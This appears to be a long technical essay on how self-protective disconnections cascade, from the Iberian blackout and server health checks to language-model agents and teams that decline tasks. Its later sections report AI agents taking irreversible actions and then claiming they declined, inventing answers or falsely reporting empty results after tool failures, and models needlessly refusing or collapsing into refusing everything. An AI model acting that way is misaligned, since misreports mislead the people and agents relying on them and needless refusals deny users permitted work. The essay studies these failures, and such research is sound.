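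The second group's disconnections are among the clearest knock-on stops documented in any field. Dividing the second group's load by the two groups' combined load gives a branching ratio of about 0.27, well below the level at which a cascade sustains itself. The ratio could be higher next time because it depends on how many data centres are close to their voltage limits and how lightly loaded the lines are.

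PJM puts the net loss at about 3,800 MW, which is less than the two groups combined, perhaps because some load had already returned. It was the largest such event PJM had experienced. In *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, Wharton (2026) gives the way data centres respond to voltage disturbances as the likely cause.

The operators of those data centres had little reason to notice a problem, because from their side the backup system had worked. According to the trade journal Power Magazine, the trouble on the grid does not appear in a data centre's own records.

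### The Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 self-protective disconnections helped bring down the grids of Spain and Portugal. More than 50 million people lost power, some of them for up to 16 hours, according to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, which summarises the 472-page report by a European panel of 49 experts. The panel's own briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), calls it the first European blackout caused by excessive voltage. (ENTSO-E is the association of Europe's grid operators.)

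In the half hour before the blackout, operators calmed two bouts of oscillation on the grid by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. These steps also left the lines more lightly loaded and the voltage higher.

Spanish solar and wind farms then made matters worse because the rules required them to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. A farm that produces 100 MW and absorbs 20 units of reactive power will absorb only 10 units if its output halves, and none if it disconnects. When large farms cut their output by about 500 MW shortly after 12:32 p.m., they absorbed less reactive power just as the grid needed them to absorb more.

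Less than a minute later, the disconnections began:

| Time | What disconnected |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW near Granada, when a transformer's overvoltage protection acted |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW across several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

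Each generator that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, which raised the voltage and triggered further disconnections. Rooftop solar panels also disconnected, and neither the national nor the local grid operators could see or control most of them.

Spain had left almost no gap between the highest voltage it allowed in normal operation and the voltage at which generators could disconnect. It let the voltage on its main lines reach 435 kilovolts, while most of Europe sets the limit at 420. Generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kilovolts, depending on their age. Some were set to disconnect at lower voltages than the rules allowed, and some disconnected instantly, without a delay to give the voltage time to fall again.

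A few plants set to disconnect at too low a voltage can cause correctly set plants to disconnect too. Suppose 20 solar farms share a line, and each one that disconnects raises the voltage by 0.5 kilovolts. Four are set to disconnect at 435 kilovolts, four at 437.5, and twelve at the required 440. If the voltage reaches 436, the first four disconnect, which raises it to 438. The next four then disconnect, which raises it to 440, and the other twelve disconnect as well. If all 20 had been set to 440, none would have disconnected.

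Emergency measures did not help. When the frequency falls too low, the grid automatically cuts off some customers to restore the balance between supply and demand. This system worked as designed in both countries, but its designers had prepared for a shortage of power, not for excessive voltage. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage further.

*Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, rejects two explanations that commentators have given for the blackout, too much renewable energy and too little inertia (the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators). In the expert panel's simulations, Spain and Portugal would have lost step with the rest of the European grid even with more inertia. More capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. Some conventional plants had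 also absorbed less than they should have, and operators had to connect voltage-lowering equipment by hand, which took too long. The panel found no single root cause, but premature disconnections turned a local voltage problem into a national one within about 20 seconds.

### Ride-through rules and who pays for them

*Ride-through* rules set out how severe a disturbance equipment must endure, and for how long, before it may disconnect. A simple rule might require a plant to stay connected for 0.3 seconds if the voltage falls to 20 per cent of normal, and for 3 seconds if it falls to 60 per cent. All six dips in Virginia would have been well within those limits. The rule also protects the owner, who may disconnect once the time is up, because an inverter that stays connected too long can burn out.

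IEEE 2800, a technical standard from 2022, sets limits of this kind for large solar, wind and battery plants, but is binding only where a regulator or grid operator adopts it. NERC's PRC-029, which US regulators approved in 2025, makes ride-through compulsory for such plants and covers what a plant actually does during a disturbance. Its predecessor mostly governed the settings of protective equipment, so some manufacturers took it to permit inverters that stayed connected but supplied no current, as many did during the Blue Cut fire.

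Progress has been slow even though the remedy is well understood. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four events between March and June 2024, nearly eight years after the Blue Cut fire. In the largest, 28 solar and wind units lost 1,046 MW of output after a short circuit that protective switches cleared normally.

Cost is one obstacle. A newer inverter may only need a changed setting, but an older one may need new hardware, so PRC-029 lets owners of existing plants claim exemptions where their equipment cannot comply. An owner that complies also accepts some extra wear and risk of damage, while most of the benefit goes to others on the grid. Without a requirement, owners will therefore tend to set their limits too tight, just as the designer of a single robot may ignore the robots stuck behind it.

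Data centres face no such duty yet. On 16 July 2026, six days before PJM's record event, the US energy regulator FERC ordered NERC to submit the first binding reliability standards for data centres by 31 December. PJM says this first set will not include ride-through requirements, which it expects in 2027. In the meantime, PJM and the local utility are considering changing the conditions for connecting data centres to the grid.

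A centre whose batteries return it to the grid automatically might need to do little more than relax the counting rule to comply. The owner would then have to rely on the grid after a third dip, and the batteries would have to cope with more frequent use. Some centres use a heavy flywheel backed by a diesel engine, and typically need a person to switch them back to the grid. Automating that would probably cost more.

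Equipment that disconnects itself also needs rules for reconnecting. If 1,500 MW of demand came back at once, it could disturb the grid as much as losing it did, so NERC wants agreements with large customers to limit how fast they reconnect. In Spain, several attempts to restart parts of the grid failed, and the experts now want clear rules for when solar plants may reconnect after a blackout.

### Health checks

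A large website runs on many interchangeable servers behind a *load balancer*, software that distributes users' requests among them. The balancer also sends each server a small test request every few seconds. If a server fails several of these *health checks* in a row, the balancer stops sending it users' requests until it passes again. Unlike a solar inverter, the server doesn't disconnect itself, but the other servers must still take over its work, as in the load-sharing model.

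The check may measure the wrong thing. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu et al., 2026) describes a case in which air conditioning failed and a server overheated. Control software put the server to sleep to cool it down. A load balancer treated the sleeping server as idle and sent it more work, so it overheated again, and the cycle repeated indefinitely.

In Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, every location failed the same check. It began during routine maintenance, when an engineer's command accidentally disconnected the network that links the company's data centres. A bug prevented a tool from blocking the command, as Facebook (2021) explained the next day.

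Facebook also ran smaller sites with name servers, which translate a web address into the numerical address of a machine. Each site announced to the rest of the internet how to reach it. If a site lost contact with the data centres, its name servers withdrew that announcement, on the assumption that the site's own connection was faulty. This works well when one site has a problem, because users are sent to another. On that day every site lost contact at once, so all the name servers withdrew their announcements. They were still working, but nobody could reach them.

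Facebook would have stayed down even if its DNS servers had remained reachable, because its data centres were cut off. But the servers' withdrawal disabled many of the internal tools that engineers normally used to find and fix faults. The engineers had to travel to the data centres, where strict security delayed them further. The withdrawal therefore probably did most of its harm by prolonging the repair.

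Power use had dropped by tens of megawatts at individual data centres, and Facebook feared that a sudden return of traffic would cause new crashes or damage electrical systems. Engineers therefore brought services back gradually, drawing on earlier drills in which they had shut down whole data centres or regions.

### Amazon, October 2025

Amazon's outage of 19 and 20 October 2025 is better evidence that the withdrawals themselves did damage. The company's cloud-computing division, AWS, published a report on it. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to an error in automated software, which deleted the internet addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other Amazon services depend on. Engineers restored the addresses in under three hours, but problems continued for most of the next day.

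One of these involved health checks. From 5:30 a.m., Amazon was bringing new servers into use before their network settings had reached them. The servers and the equipment that directed traffic to them often failed their checks while working properly. They then passed the next check and failed again, so the system kept removing and restoring them. This slowed the health-check system, and the delays triggered another automatic safeguard, which stopped sending traffic to whole groups of data centres. Some customers' remaining servers could not carry the load.

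At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off this safeguard. All the healthy capacity came back into use, and the connection errors stopped even though other problems continued. This makes the effect of withdrawal easier to isolate than in the 2010 flash crash, where studies could not separate it from the effect of selling. Amazon has since planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail.

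### Failures that outlast their cause

Another problem that night continued for three hours after its cause was gone. Amazon uses a program to track the physical servers available to customers, and each server needs a regularly renewed "lease" from it. Many leases expired while the database was down. When the database returned, the program tried to renew them all, but the queue was so long that attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added more work to the queue. Engineers ended the loop by limiting incoming work and restarting the program's machines, which emptied the queue.

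*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Bronson et al., 2021) gave such events their name. A *metastable failure* continues after its trigger has ended because the system's own response keeps it going. The usual cause is retries. When a program gets no answer, it sends its request again, which helps if the first request was lost but adds work if the server is busy.

Farahbakhsh and colleagues simulate a server that can answer 35 requests per time step and normally receives 30. Clients resend any request that goes unanswered for 4 steps. The server can therefore tolerate a queue of about 140 requests, which is 4 steps' work.

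Suppose demand doubles to 60, so the queue grows by 25 per step. If the surge lasts 3 steps, the queue reaches 75, nobody resends anything, and the server clears the backlog in another 15 steps. If it lasts 8 steps, the queue reaches at least 200 and new requests wait more than 5 steps, so each client sends its request at least twice. Even after demand returns to 30, at least 60 requests arrive per step, and the queue keeps growing.

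Recovery gets harder the longer it takes. With 500 requests in the queue, a new one waits about 14 steps, long enough for its client to send it four times. Demand would have to fall below about 9 new requests per step, less than a third of its normal level, before the server could catch up. Clients can prevent this by waiting longer before each retry. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to have the server answer new requests before repeated ones, which avoids the extra waiting.

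Such failures are uncommon but long-lasting. In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues searched public incident reports from organisations of many sizes. Presenting the results, Huang (2022) counted 21 metastable failures in more than 600 reports. They most commonly lasted 4 to 10 hours, and retries sustained more than half of them. Public reports probably overrepresent serious incidents, so these figures don't show how common the problem is overall.

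The engineer Marc Brooker (2021) welcomed the work of Bronson and colleagues but thought they overstated how new it was, since control engineers and people who study hospitals already knew about this kind of loop. His criticism is fair, and it makes the idea more useful here, because a loop that appears in such different fields is unlikely to depend on the details of computer servers.

Withdrawal can sustain a loop of this kind without any retries. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied an incident at a large gaming company, where a manager program put a server to sleep and woke a spare whenever the server missed its regular signals. After some servers crashed, the others became too busy to send their signals on time, so the program put them to sleep as well. Servers went to sleep at once, but spares took longer to wake. By the time the spares were ready, too few servers were working, so the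 spares were overloaded too. The number of working servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered.

The proposed remedy changes only the timing. The program wakes a spare immediately but waits before putting the unresponsive server to sleep, because an overloaded server that answers slowly is better than none. The wait must be longer than the waking time plus the interval between checks. If waking takes 60 seconds and checks are 10 seconds apart, it must exceed 70 seconds. Farahbakhsh and colleagues proved that the number of working servers then recovers, assuming that crashed servers eventually return and that overload ends as soon as enough servers are running.

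### When to ignore the health checks

Some load balancers have a *panic threshold*. When the share of servers that look healthy falls below it, the balancer ignores the health checks and sends requests to every server. Envoy, a widely used open-source balancer, does this by default when fewer than half look healthy.

Suppose ten servers can each handle 100 requests a second, and 600 arrive. Five servers fail their health checks. The result depends on whether they are really broken:

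| | Balancer uses only the five healthy-looking servers | Balancer uses all ten |
|---|---|---|
| The five failed checks are false alarms | 500 answered at best | 600 answered |
| The five servers are broken | 500 answered at best | 300 answered |

If the five remaining servers can reject the extra 100 requests and keep running, ignoring the checks gets more requests answered only when the chance of a false alarm is above two in three. But overloaded servers often slow down, fail their own checks and drop out too. If that is likely, the balancer should use all ten servers even when the alarms are probably real, because the working servers would still answer 300 requests instead of none.

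Many simultaneous failures are also a reason to doubt the checks. If each server is broken 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, at least five of the ten will be broken in only about one check in 40 million. If the health-check system itself breaks down once in 100,000 checks, a breakdown is about 400 times as likely to be the cause as five or more broken servers. Servers do sometimes fail together, for example when they share a power supply, so the real odds are less extreme. Still, although a single failed check is good evidence that a server is broken, five at once are often better evidence of a fault in the checker or in something the servers share.

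The threshold should depend on the load. In this example, the service needs six working servers, so the balancer should start ignoring the checks when fewer than 60 per cent look healthy. With Envoy's default of 50 per cent, five servers would have to carry 120 requests each, and the balancer would step in only after overload had made another server fail. (Capping withdrawals in other kinds of fleet raises wider design questions.)

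### What carries over to learned agents

Timing rules carry over fairly directly to AI systems. If headlights dazzle a robot's camera, the robot could follow its last safe path for half a second before braking, much as an inverter can wait for a distorted wave to pass. This only works if the robot has enough clear space ahead to keep moving for that long. An operator can also keep a slow agent in service until a replacement is ready.

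Limits are harder to transfer to AI systems. A voltage of 440 kilovolts means the same thing at every power plant, so a regulator can put it in a rule and an engineer can test for it. Because an uncertainty score of 0.7 is meaningful only for the model that produced it, a ride-through rule for robotaxis would have to describe situations, such as a junction where the traffic signals are out and the car must cross without asking for help. No regulator could list every unfamiliar situation in advance.

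A panic threshold is more dangerous for agents that act in the physical world. If a balancer wrongly sends a request to a broken server, the client can send it again, but if an operator wrongly overrides a car that stopped because it can't see the road, somebody may die. Mass alarms are also harder to dismiss when the agents share a model, because a dust storm may have left all of them unable to see. The method is better suited to software agents whose mistakes people can easily undo.

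Withdrawals by learned agents would also be harder to investigate and fix. NERC traced 700 MW of lost solar power to one frequency limit and a 10-millisecond setting, and the manufacturers could change that setting without affecting anything else. With a learned agent, investigators might see in the logs that its uncertainty score rose, but not why, and retraining it to keep acting in that situation could change its behaviour in others.

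Operators of learned agents could copy Facebook's drills almost unchanged, because the drills don't depend on knowing why an agent stops. They could deliberately halt a tenth of a fleet, watch how the rest respond, and then repeat the test with a larger share. Before October 2021, Facebook had rehearsed losing an entire region but never the network that connected its regions.

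## Language-model agents that decline to act, alone and in teams

An agent built on a large language model receives a task in words, plans its steps and calls *tools*, which are programs that let it search a database, send an email or move money. It withdraws by writing something other than the next tool call. A solar inverter disconnects when a reading passes a limit that an engineer set, but an agent usually has no such limit, and whether it withdraws depends mostly on its training and instructions.

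Suppose an online shop uses such an agent for refunds, and a customer who placed two orders yesterday asks for a refund on "my last order". The agent can refuse because it can't tell which order the customer means. It can ask the customer, or hand the case over to a human clerk. Or it can look up both orders and then stop without issuing a refund or explaining why. The agent issues no refund in any of the four cases, but after a silent halt nobody learns that the refund is not coming. The customer waits, and any other agent that reads the record may treat the case as closed.

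### Why a test must also reward acting

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on pairs of tasks, so that an agent cannot get full marks by never acting. Both tasks in a pair run in the same simulated software and differ in one detail. In one task, the agent has everything it needs. In the other, a change to the instruction, the data or the tools gives it a good reason not to act. The agent passes the pair only if it acts in the first task and explicitly declines or asks a question in the second.

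An agent that always acts or always declines therefore scores zero. An agent that acts at random with probability *q* passes a pair with probability *q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 25 per cent.

The test has 263 pairs and covers eight kinds of reasons to decline. Five are visible from the start: a missing detail, an ambiguous instruction, conflicting constraints, unusually high stakes, and the lack of a suitable tool. The other three arise during the work, when a tool fails, two pieces of evidence conflict, or a new risk appears.

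None of the 17 models that Liu and colleagues tested passed 60 per cent of the pairs, and 13 passed fewer than half.

| Model | Acted when it should | Declined when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of all 17 | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

Multiplying the first two columns gives almost exactly the third, as one would expect if a model's skill at a task were unrelated to whether it notices a reason to leave the task alone. A pair-by-pair comparison confirms this, with an average correlation of −0.10.

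The models did best when they lacked a suitable tool, passing 67 per cent of those pairs, and worst when evidence conflicted, passing 28 per cent. In 74 per cent of the cases where a problem emerged during the work and the agent failed to decline, a tool had already returned the result that revealed the problem.

Higher stakes made little difference either. Under Chow's rule, an agent should decline more readily when a mistake would do more harm. But the models declined correctly in 58.5 per cent of the tasks that would have changed something, such as deleting a file, and in 61.8 per cent of those that only required a report.

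### Declining after the irreversible step

In one task, a travel agent program is told to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one. A careful agent would check for a seat before cancelling. Seven models cancelled first and then pointed out that the instructions for the new booking contradicted each other. Declining at that point did not help the traveller, who had already lost the original seat.

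Across all the tasks that called for declining, the agents declined properly in 59.9 per cent of runs and went ahead in 19.7 per cent. In another 17.8 per cent they held back without saying so, which Liu and colleagues count as a failure. In the remaining 2.6 per cent, or 115 runs, the agent took the critical action and then reported that it had declined. GPT-5.1 did this in about one in ten of the tasks that would have changed something.

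These late refusals are rare but especially dangerous in a team, because other agents will plan as if the action had not been taken. A second agent that reads "I did not make the transfer" may make it again. Somebody has to check the log of actions, because the mistake can't be detected from the agent's message. The drone planner described earlier avoids the equivalent mistake by never taking a step that would leave it unable to carry out its escape plan.

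Liu and colleagues tested models available by May 2026, and nobody seems to have published scores for later ones. Earlier results give little guidance on how later models would score, because the trend differed between model families. Newer Claude and Gemini models were better at declining than older ones, by 13 and 22 percentage points respectively, while newer models in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at acting but worse at declining.

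### Training a model to fall back

Part of the reason models act too readily is the way developers train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and the training software strengthens whatever earned a reward. If only success earns anything, a wild guess is never worse than an honest refusal. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, add a middle level:

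- a success earns 1;
- a fallback, such as declining or undoing changes, earns *c*, a number between 0 and 1;
- an error earns 0.

By Chow's rule, a model that would succeed with probability *q* should try only when *q* is above *c*.

The difficulty is getting a model to learn this. The usual method, the *policy gradient*, adjusts the model in small steps to raise its average reward,

p(success) + c × p(fallback).

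Early in training, a model may solve only 10 per cent of its problems. If *c* is 0.4, falling back earns more reward than trying on most of them, so training pushes the model towards falling back before it has learned to solve anything, and it gets stuck there. If it falls back 99 per cent of the time and makes 16 attempts at each problem, all 16 attempts will be fallbacks on 85 per cent of problems. Those attempts all earn the same reward, so the training software has nothing to compare. Arora and colleagues proved that the push away from any such habit shrinks in proportion to the model's chance of doing anything else.

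Arora and colleagues first demonstrated the collapse with a small neural network, not a language model, that steers through a maze. It can head for a goal that it must reach within 50 steps, or for a safe square that is always easy to reach. With *c* at 0.4, two standard methods soon led it to choose the safe square every time. The researchers then varied *c* for one of these methods. At 0.1 the network almost stopped using the safe square, at 0.2 it made some progress and then stalled, and at every value they tried from 0.3 upwards it stopped heading for the goal entirely. A language model with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on mathematics problems with *c* at 0.4, also ended up declining all of its training problems.

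Their remedy, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) × log p(success) + c × log(1 − p(error)).

The logarithm of a probability falls without limit as the probability approaches zero, so a model that has nearly stopped succeeding gets a strong push to try again. The simplest possible policy has one adjustable score for each outcome. If such a policy falls back 99.8 per cent of the time and succeeds 0.1 per cent of the time, and *c* is 0.4, the usual objective pushes up the score for success with a strength of 0.0006, and the new one with a strength of 0.6.

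In practice, the software gives rare successes more weight. A lone success in 16 attempts counts eight times as much as each of eight successes in 16 attempts. This weighting doesn't help when every attempt fails, which fits the finding that more attempts per problem improved results, especially when *c* was high.

The new objective lets a model keep learning, but the model also has to guess some of the time. Suppose it would solve a problem with probability *q* and can't tell in advance which attempts will work. It does best under the new objective by always trying when *q* is at least *c*, and otherwise by trying with probability (1 − c)/(1 − q). With *c* at 0.8 and *q* at 0.5, it should try 40 per cent of the time, whereas under the plain three-level reward it should never try.

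Arora and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model at five levels of *c*, adding a sentence to each problem to indicate how careful the model should be. They tested it on AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students. The model gave wrong answers to 79.1 per cent of the problems with the boldest wording and 8.9 per cent with the most cautious. The share it solved fell by only 3.1 percentage points.

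That is a large gain in safety for a small loss, though the model remained weak. It solved at most 20.9 per cent of the problems with the boldest wording, so with the most cautious wording it solved at most 17.8 per cent and declined at least 73 per cent. At least a third of the answers it gave with the most cautious wording were wrong, even though the highest level of *c* was 0.8. The new objective permits guessing, which may explain part of this.

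In the puzzle game Minesweeper, rewarding the fallback also improved the success rate. A language model trained with *c* at 0.5 completed 77.4 per cent of its games and hit a mine in 6 per cent. One trained without a fallback reward completed 67.4 per cent and hit a mine in 17 per cent, making most of its errors late in the game, when a gamble was its only remaining chance of a reward. A third model, trained with the usual method and the same fallback reward, never hit a mine but never finished a game, so it would rank first if only errors were counted.

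A collapse that complete would be obvious before release, but a partial one might not be, for example if the model learned to decline one uncommon kind of request. Every agent running on that model would then decline those requests, so a change in customers' needs that made them common could lead to a common-cause stop. Arora and colleagues have not tested their method on coding agents or long tasks, where such gaps would be harder to find.

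### What a coordinator receives when a sub-agent declines

Many companies divide work among several agents. A *coordinator* splits up each request, sends the parts to specialised sub-agents and combines their results. Suppose a shop owner asks such a team to send a discount code to customers who have visited several times without buying. One sub-agent makes the customer list, a second writes the message and a third sends it. The first can't count visits, so it has to decline.

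If the search sub-agent returns nothing, the coordinator sees an empty list, which could mean that no customers match or that the search never ran. The coordinator will probably tell the owner that nobody qualifies, and the other two sub-agents will never start. *SilentProbe* (2026) measured how agents respond when a tool returns no results. Only 11 of 94 such runs included a second search with different terms, and none of those searches found anything. When the tool had failed silently, agents falsely reported that nothing existed in 41 per cent of cases and invented a figure in 12 per cent.

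If the sub-agent refuses without giving a reason, the coordinator can detect that the list is missing, but cannot determine whether to retry, ask the owner or use another sub-agent. The nearest measurement again concerns tools rather than teammates. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) made tools fail during tasks that all had another route to the answer. After a "permission denied" error, 78.1 per cent of runs ended with an honest report of failure, 15.3 per cent with an invented answer, and only 6.6 per cent with the right one. In most runs, therefore, the agent stopped too, when it might have reached the answer another way. When the tool instead returned plausible but incomplete data, 38.3 per cent of runs ended with an invented answer.

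If the sub-agent reports that the request belongs to another sub-agent, the coordinator can forward it. The other sub-agent marks the customers who visited repeatedly, the first one builds the list from those marks, and the message goes out. The first sub-agent has declined the original task, but the rest of the team can continue.

In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) compared different kinds of refusal by a search tool. They removed the answers to several hundred questions from a large collection of Wikipedia passages, so declining to answer was always the right response, and varied what the tool returned. The table gives averages for three models, Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5.

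| What the search tool returned | Questions the agents declined |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| The same passages with a warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A bare refusal | 79.5% |
| A refusal with an explanation | 83.7% |
| A refusal with an explanation and a suggested next step | 92.5% |

A bare refusal worked no better than an empty list, and the explanation added only about 4 percentage points. The suggested next step added another 9, mostly because of its effect on Haiku.

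Two newer and stronger models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, behaved differently. They declined 1.4 per cent of the questions when the tool worked as usual and 3.2 per cent when it refused with an explanation. Instead they answered from memory, and were right about 39 per cent of the time without any passage to support them. Up to 43 per cent of their answers were wrong. Adding a standing instruction to decline when evidence was missing raised the share of questions they declined to only 17.3 per cent.

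An agent like this keeps a refusal from spreading, but partly by filling in missing information incorrectly. A team that never seems to stop may therefore work no better than one that often stops.

### Four reasons for declining

In *EARS*, Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested refusals with reasons in a working assistant for merchants on the e-commerce platform Shopify. They trained two sub-agents to give one of four reasons and a short explanation when they refused.

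| Reason | What it means | What the coordinator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous query | The request has several possible meanings | Ask the merchant which one is right |
| Insufficient input | The aim is clear but a detail is missing | Ask for the detail |
| Missing capability | The sub-agent cannot do this | Explain the limit and offer an alternative |
| Misrouting | The request belongs to another sub-agent | Send it there |

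One merchant asked for male customers between 30 and 50, but the system doesn't let merchants filter customers by age or gender. Without the training, the sub-agent searched for customers with the tag "male" and found none, so the assistant reported that no such customers existed. After the training, the sub-agent gave "missing capability" as its reason for declining, and the assistant told the merchant which filters were available.

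The training raised the share of correct sub-agent responses from 68.5 to 78.9 per cent. Listing the four reasons in the sub-agents' instructions, without training, raised it only to 70.5 per cent.

The headline figure is weak evidence of recovery, because it counts a correct refusal as a correct response. Of the 4,000 requests in the test, 476 should have been declined. The improvement was 416 requests, so it could have come almost entirely from declining properly. A trial in June 2026, in which experts judged 2,000 real requests, provides better evidence. They rated the whole team's response successful in 84 per cent of cases with the newly trained sub-agents and 71.5 per cent with the existing system.

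Neither comparison isolates the effect of giving a reason. The original sub-agents had no training in declining, so nobody knows how much of the gain they would have achieved by refusing at the right time without giving a reason.

### Whether refusals spread through a team

Research on failures in teams of language-model agents mostly concerns mistakes that one agent passes to the next. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and colleagues, 2025) sorts such failures into types. As Xie and colleagues summarise it, many arose because agents did not ask for clarification, withheld information or ignored what other agents sent them. An agent that stops without telling the others could contribute to any of these problems.

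*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways in which a company's team of agents can fail. These include unreliable results that pass from agent to agent, agents that reinforce each other's errors, and similar models that share a weakness. A list of agent failures in *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) includes cascades across connected systems but has no category for an agent that declines or halts.

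A few experiments remove a team member. *PublicAgent* (2025) describes a team that answers questions using public data. Removing either the agent that finds the data or the one that analyses it often left the team unable to produce anything useful. The team still produced an answer without the agent that interprets the question or the one that writes the report, but the answer was worse. An agent's position therefore matters, as it did in Motter's simulated networks. But an agent absent from the start is a simpler case than one that declines halfway through and sends a message about it.

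No published experiment seems to have tested whether one agent's refusal makes its teammates more likely to refuse. But there is evidence that what happens earlier in a session can change how often a single agent holds back. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents*, Sun, Liu and Weng (2026) gave agents harmful requests either at the start of a session or after a series of ordinary tasks. The small model Llama-3.1-8B avoided doing harm in 5.7 per cent of cases at the start and in 57.8 per cent after 20 ordinary tasks. None of those tasks called for a refusal, so the result doesn't show that one refusal makes another more likely. However, if agents in a team share a written record, they read each other's refusals, which could plausibly affect how readily they decline.

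An experiment could estimate the branching ratio *R*, the average number of further refusals that each refusal directly causes, by running each job twice with the same team of ten agents. Every agent would work normally in the first run, and researchers would force one randomly chosen agent to decline in the second. Suppose that, among the other nine agents, an average of 0.3 decline in the normal runs and 1.1 in the runs with a forced refusal. Each forced refusal then causes an average of 0.8 more, which makes 1.8 refusals in total. Setting 1/(1 − *R*) equal to 1.8 gives an *R* of about 0.44, although the formula is only approximate for such a small team.

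The researchers would then need to find out why the other agents declined. Some can't work without the output of the agent that declined first, and are right to stop. To detect imitation, the researchers should also include agents whose work doesn't depend on that output. If these agents decline more often when they can read the refusal than when it is hidden from them, the refusal itself is spreading. Repeating the runs with the first agent returning nothing, a bare refusal or a refusal with a reason would show which response spreads least. Using a mixture of models would show whether similarity between agents affects the spread.

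The researchers would also have to count invented results, since a team whose agents make things up would have a misleadingly low *R*. The simulated teams in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) would be a good starting point. Each agent runs in a sealed environment with its own tools, and no agent can complete the task alone. The researchers would only need to add some agents with independent work.

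### Too much declining or too little

So far, most of the measured harm comes from agents that decline too rarely. In AgentAbstain, the average model failed to decline in about 41 per cent of the cases where it should have. In 19 per cent of the cases where it should have acted, it either declined or tried and failed. There was a similar imbalance in the Shopify trial, even after training. The sub-agents declined 70 per cent of the requests that they should have declined, and 93 per cent of their refusals were justified. So for every 100 requests that they should have declined, they went ahead with 30, and they needlessly declined about 5 others.

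These ratios depend on how often declining is the right choice. It was right in half of AgentAbstain's tasks, far more than in most jobs. Suppose it is right for 20 tasks in 1,000. The average model would wrongly go ahead with about 8 of them. If it also needlessly declined 1 per cent of the other 980, it would make about 10 more mistakes. Needless refusals could therefore outnumber wrong actions in ordinary use, even for a model that does badly on a test of restraint.

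Needless refusals also add up in a team. If a job needs five sub-agents and each needlessly declines 3 per cent of its tasks, about 14 per cent of jobs fail. With 20 sub-agents, the figure is 46 per cent. A coordinator that can get half of the declined tasks done, by asking a question or using another sub-agent, reduces these figures to about 7 and 26 per cent.

Some mistakes do much more harm than others, so counting them is not enough. A customer can usually repeat a request that an agent needlessly declined, but may never recover money that the agent sent to the wrong account. In one AgentAbstain task, three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account did not hold enough. A needless refusal does serious harm mainly when other people or agents are waiting for the result. The language-model traders that held their shares, for example, did no harm in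 a market with other buyers. The case for more caution is therefore strongest for irreversible actions and weakest for routine steps that a whole team depends on. However, the models in AgentAbstain declined about equally often whether or not the action would change anything.

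## Designing fallbacks for many agents at once

Chow's rule depends on a penalty for stopping, which designers usually set as if the agent worked alone. In a fleet, the penalty should rise each time an agent stops, because the agents still running have more work to cover and less room to move.

### Counting the agents that have already stopped

Suppose that in a fleet of 100 agents, continuing causes a harm of 100 with probability *p*, while stopping costs 1 plus 0.1 for each agent that has already stopped. If *n* agents have stopped, the next one should stop when

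100p > 1 + 0.1n.

The threshold for *p* is 1 per cent when no agent has stopped and 10 per cent when 90 have.

If a change in conditions exposes every agent to a 5 per cent risk and they decide one after another, the first 40 stop and the other 60 continue. The expected total loss is 418, compared with 500 if they all continue and 595 if they all stop. The rule therefore limits mass false alarms and knock-on stops caused by too much work, but it can't help a robot that is stuck behind another one.

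This benefit depends on the agents deciding one after another. If a common cause reaches them all in the same second, each counts zero stopped agents and all 100 stop. The same happens if communication fails and every agent assumes a count of zero. If they assume a high count instead, they take larger risks when they have the least information.

Agents without a count could decide at random whether to stop. If each stops with probability 0.4, about 40 stop and the expected loss is 419, almost as low as with counting. But an agent can choose that probability only if it knows the whole fleet faces the same risk. If it is the only one facing the risk, it should stop.

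The rule also makes agents more likely to act in the worst conditions. Ninety stopped agents may be a sign of danger that the next agent's sensors have missed. Suppose conditions are either harmless, with *p* at 1 per cent, or dangerous, with *p* at 20 per cent, and that an agent estimates *p* at 5 per cent from its own readings. If 90 stops are ten times as likely in dangerous conditions as in harmless ones, the agent should raise its estimate to about 15 per cent. That is above the threshold of 10 per cent, so it should stop as well.

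If all the agents share one detector, however, the 90 stops may add almost nothing to what the agent has already measured, and the agent should carry on. Designers therefore need to know how similar the detectors are before deciding how an agent should respond to the number of stops.

### Limits on how many may stop

A blunter option is to cap withdrawals, for example by requiring an agent to get one of a fixed number of permits before it can withdraw. This limits the size of a mass stop whatever its cause. Panic thresholds for servers, ride-through rules for power plants and quoting duties for market makers similarly keep them working when their own safeguards would take them out of service.

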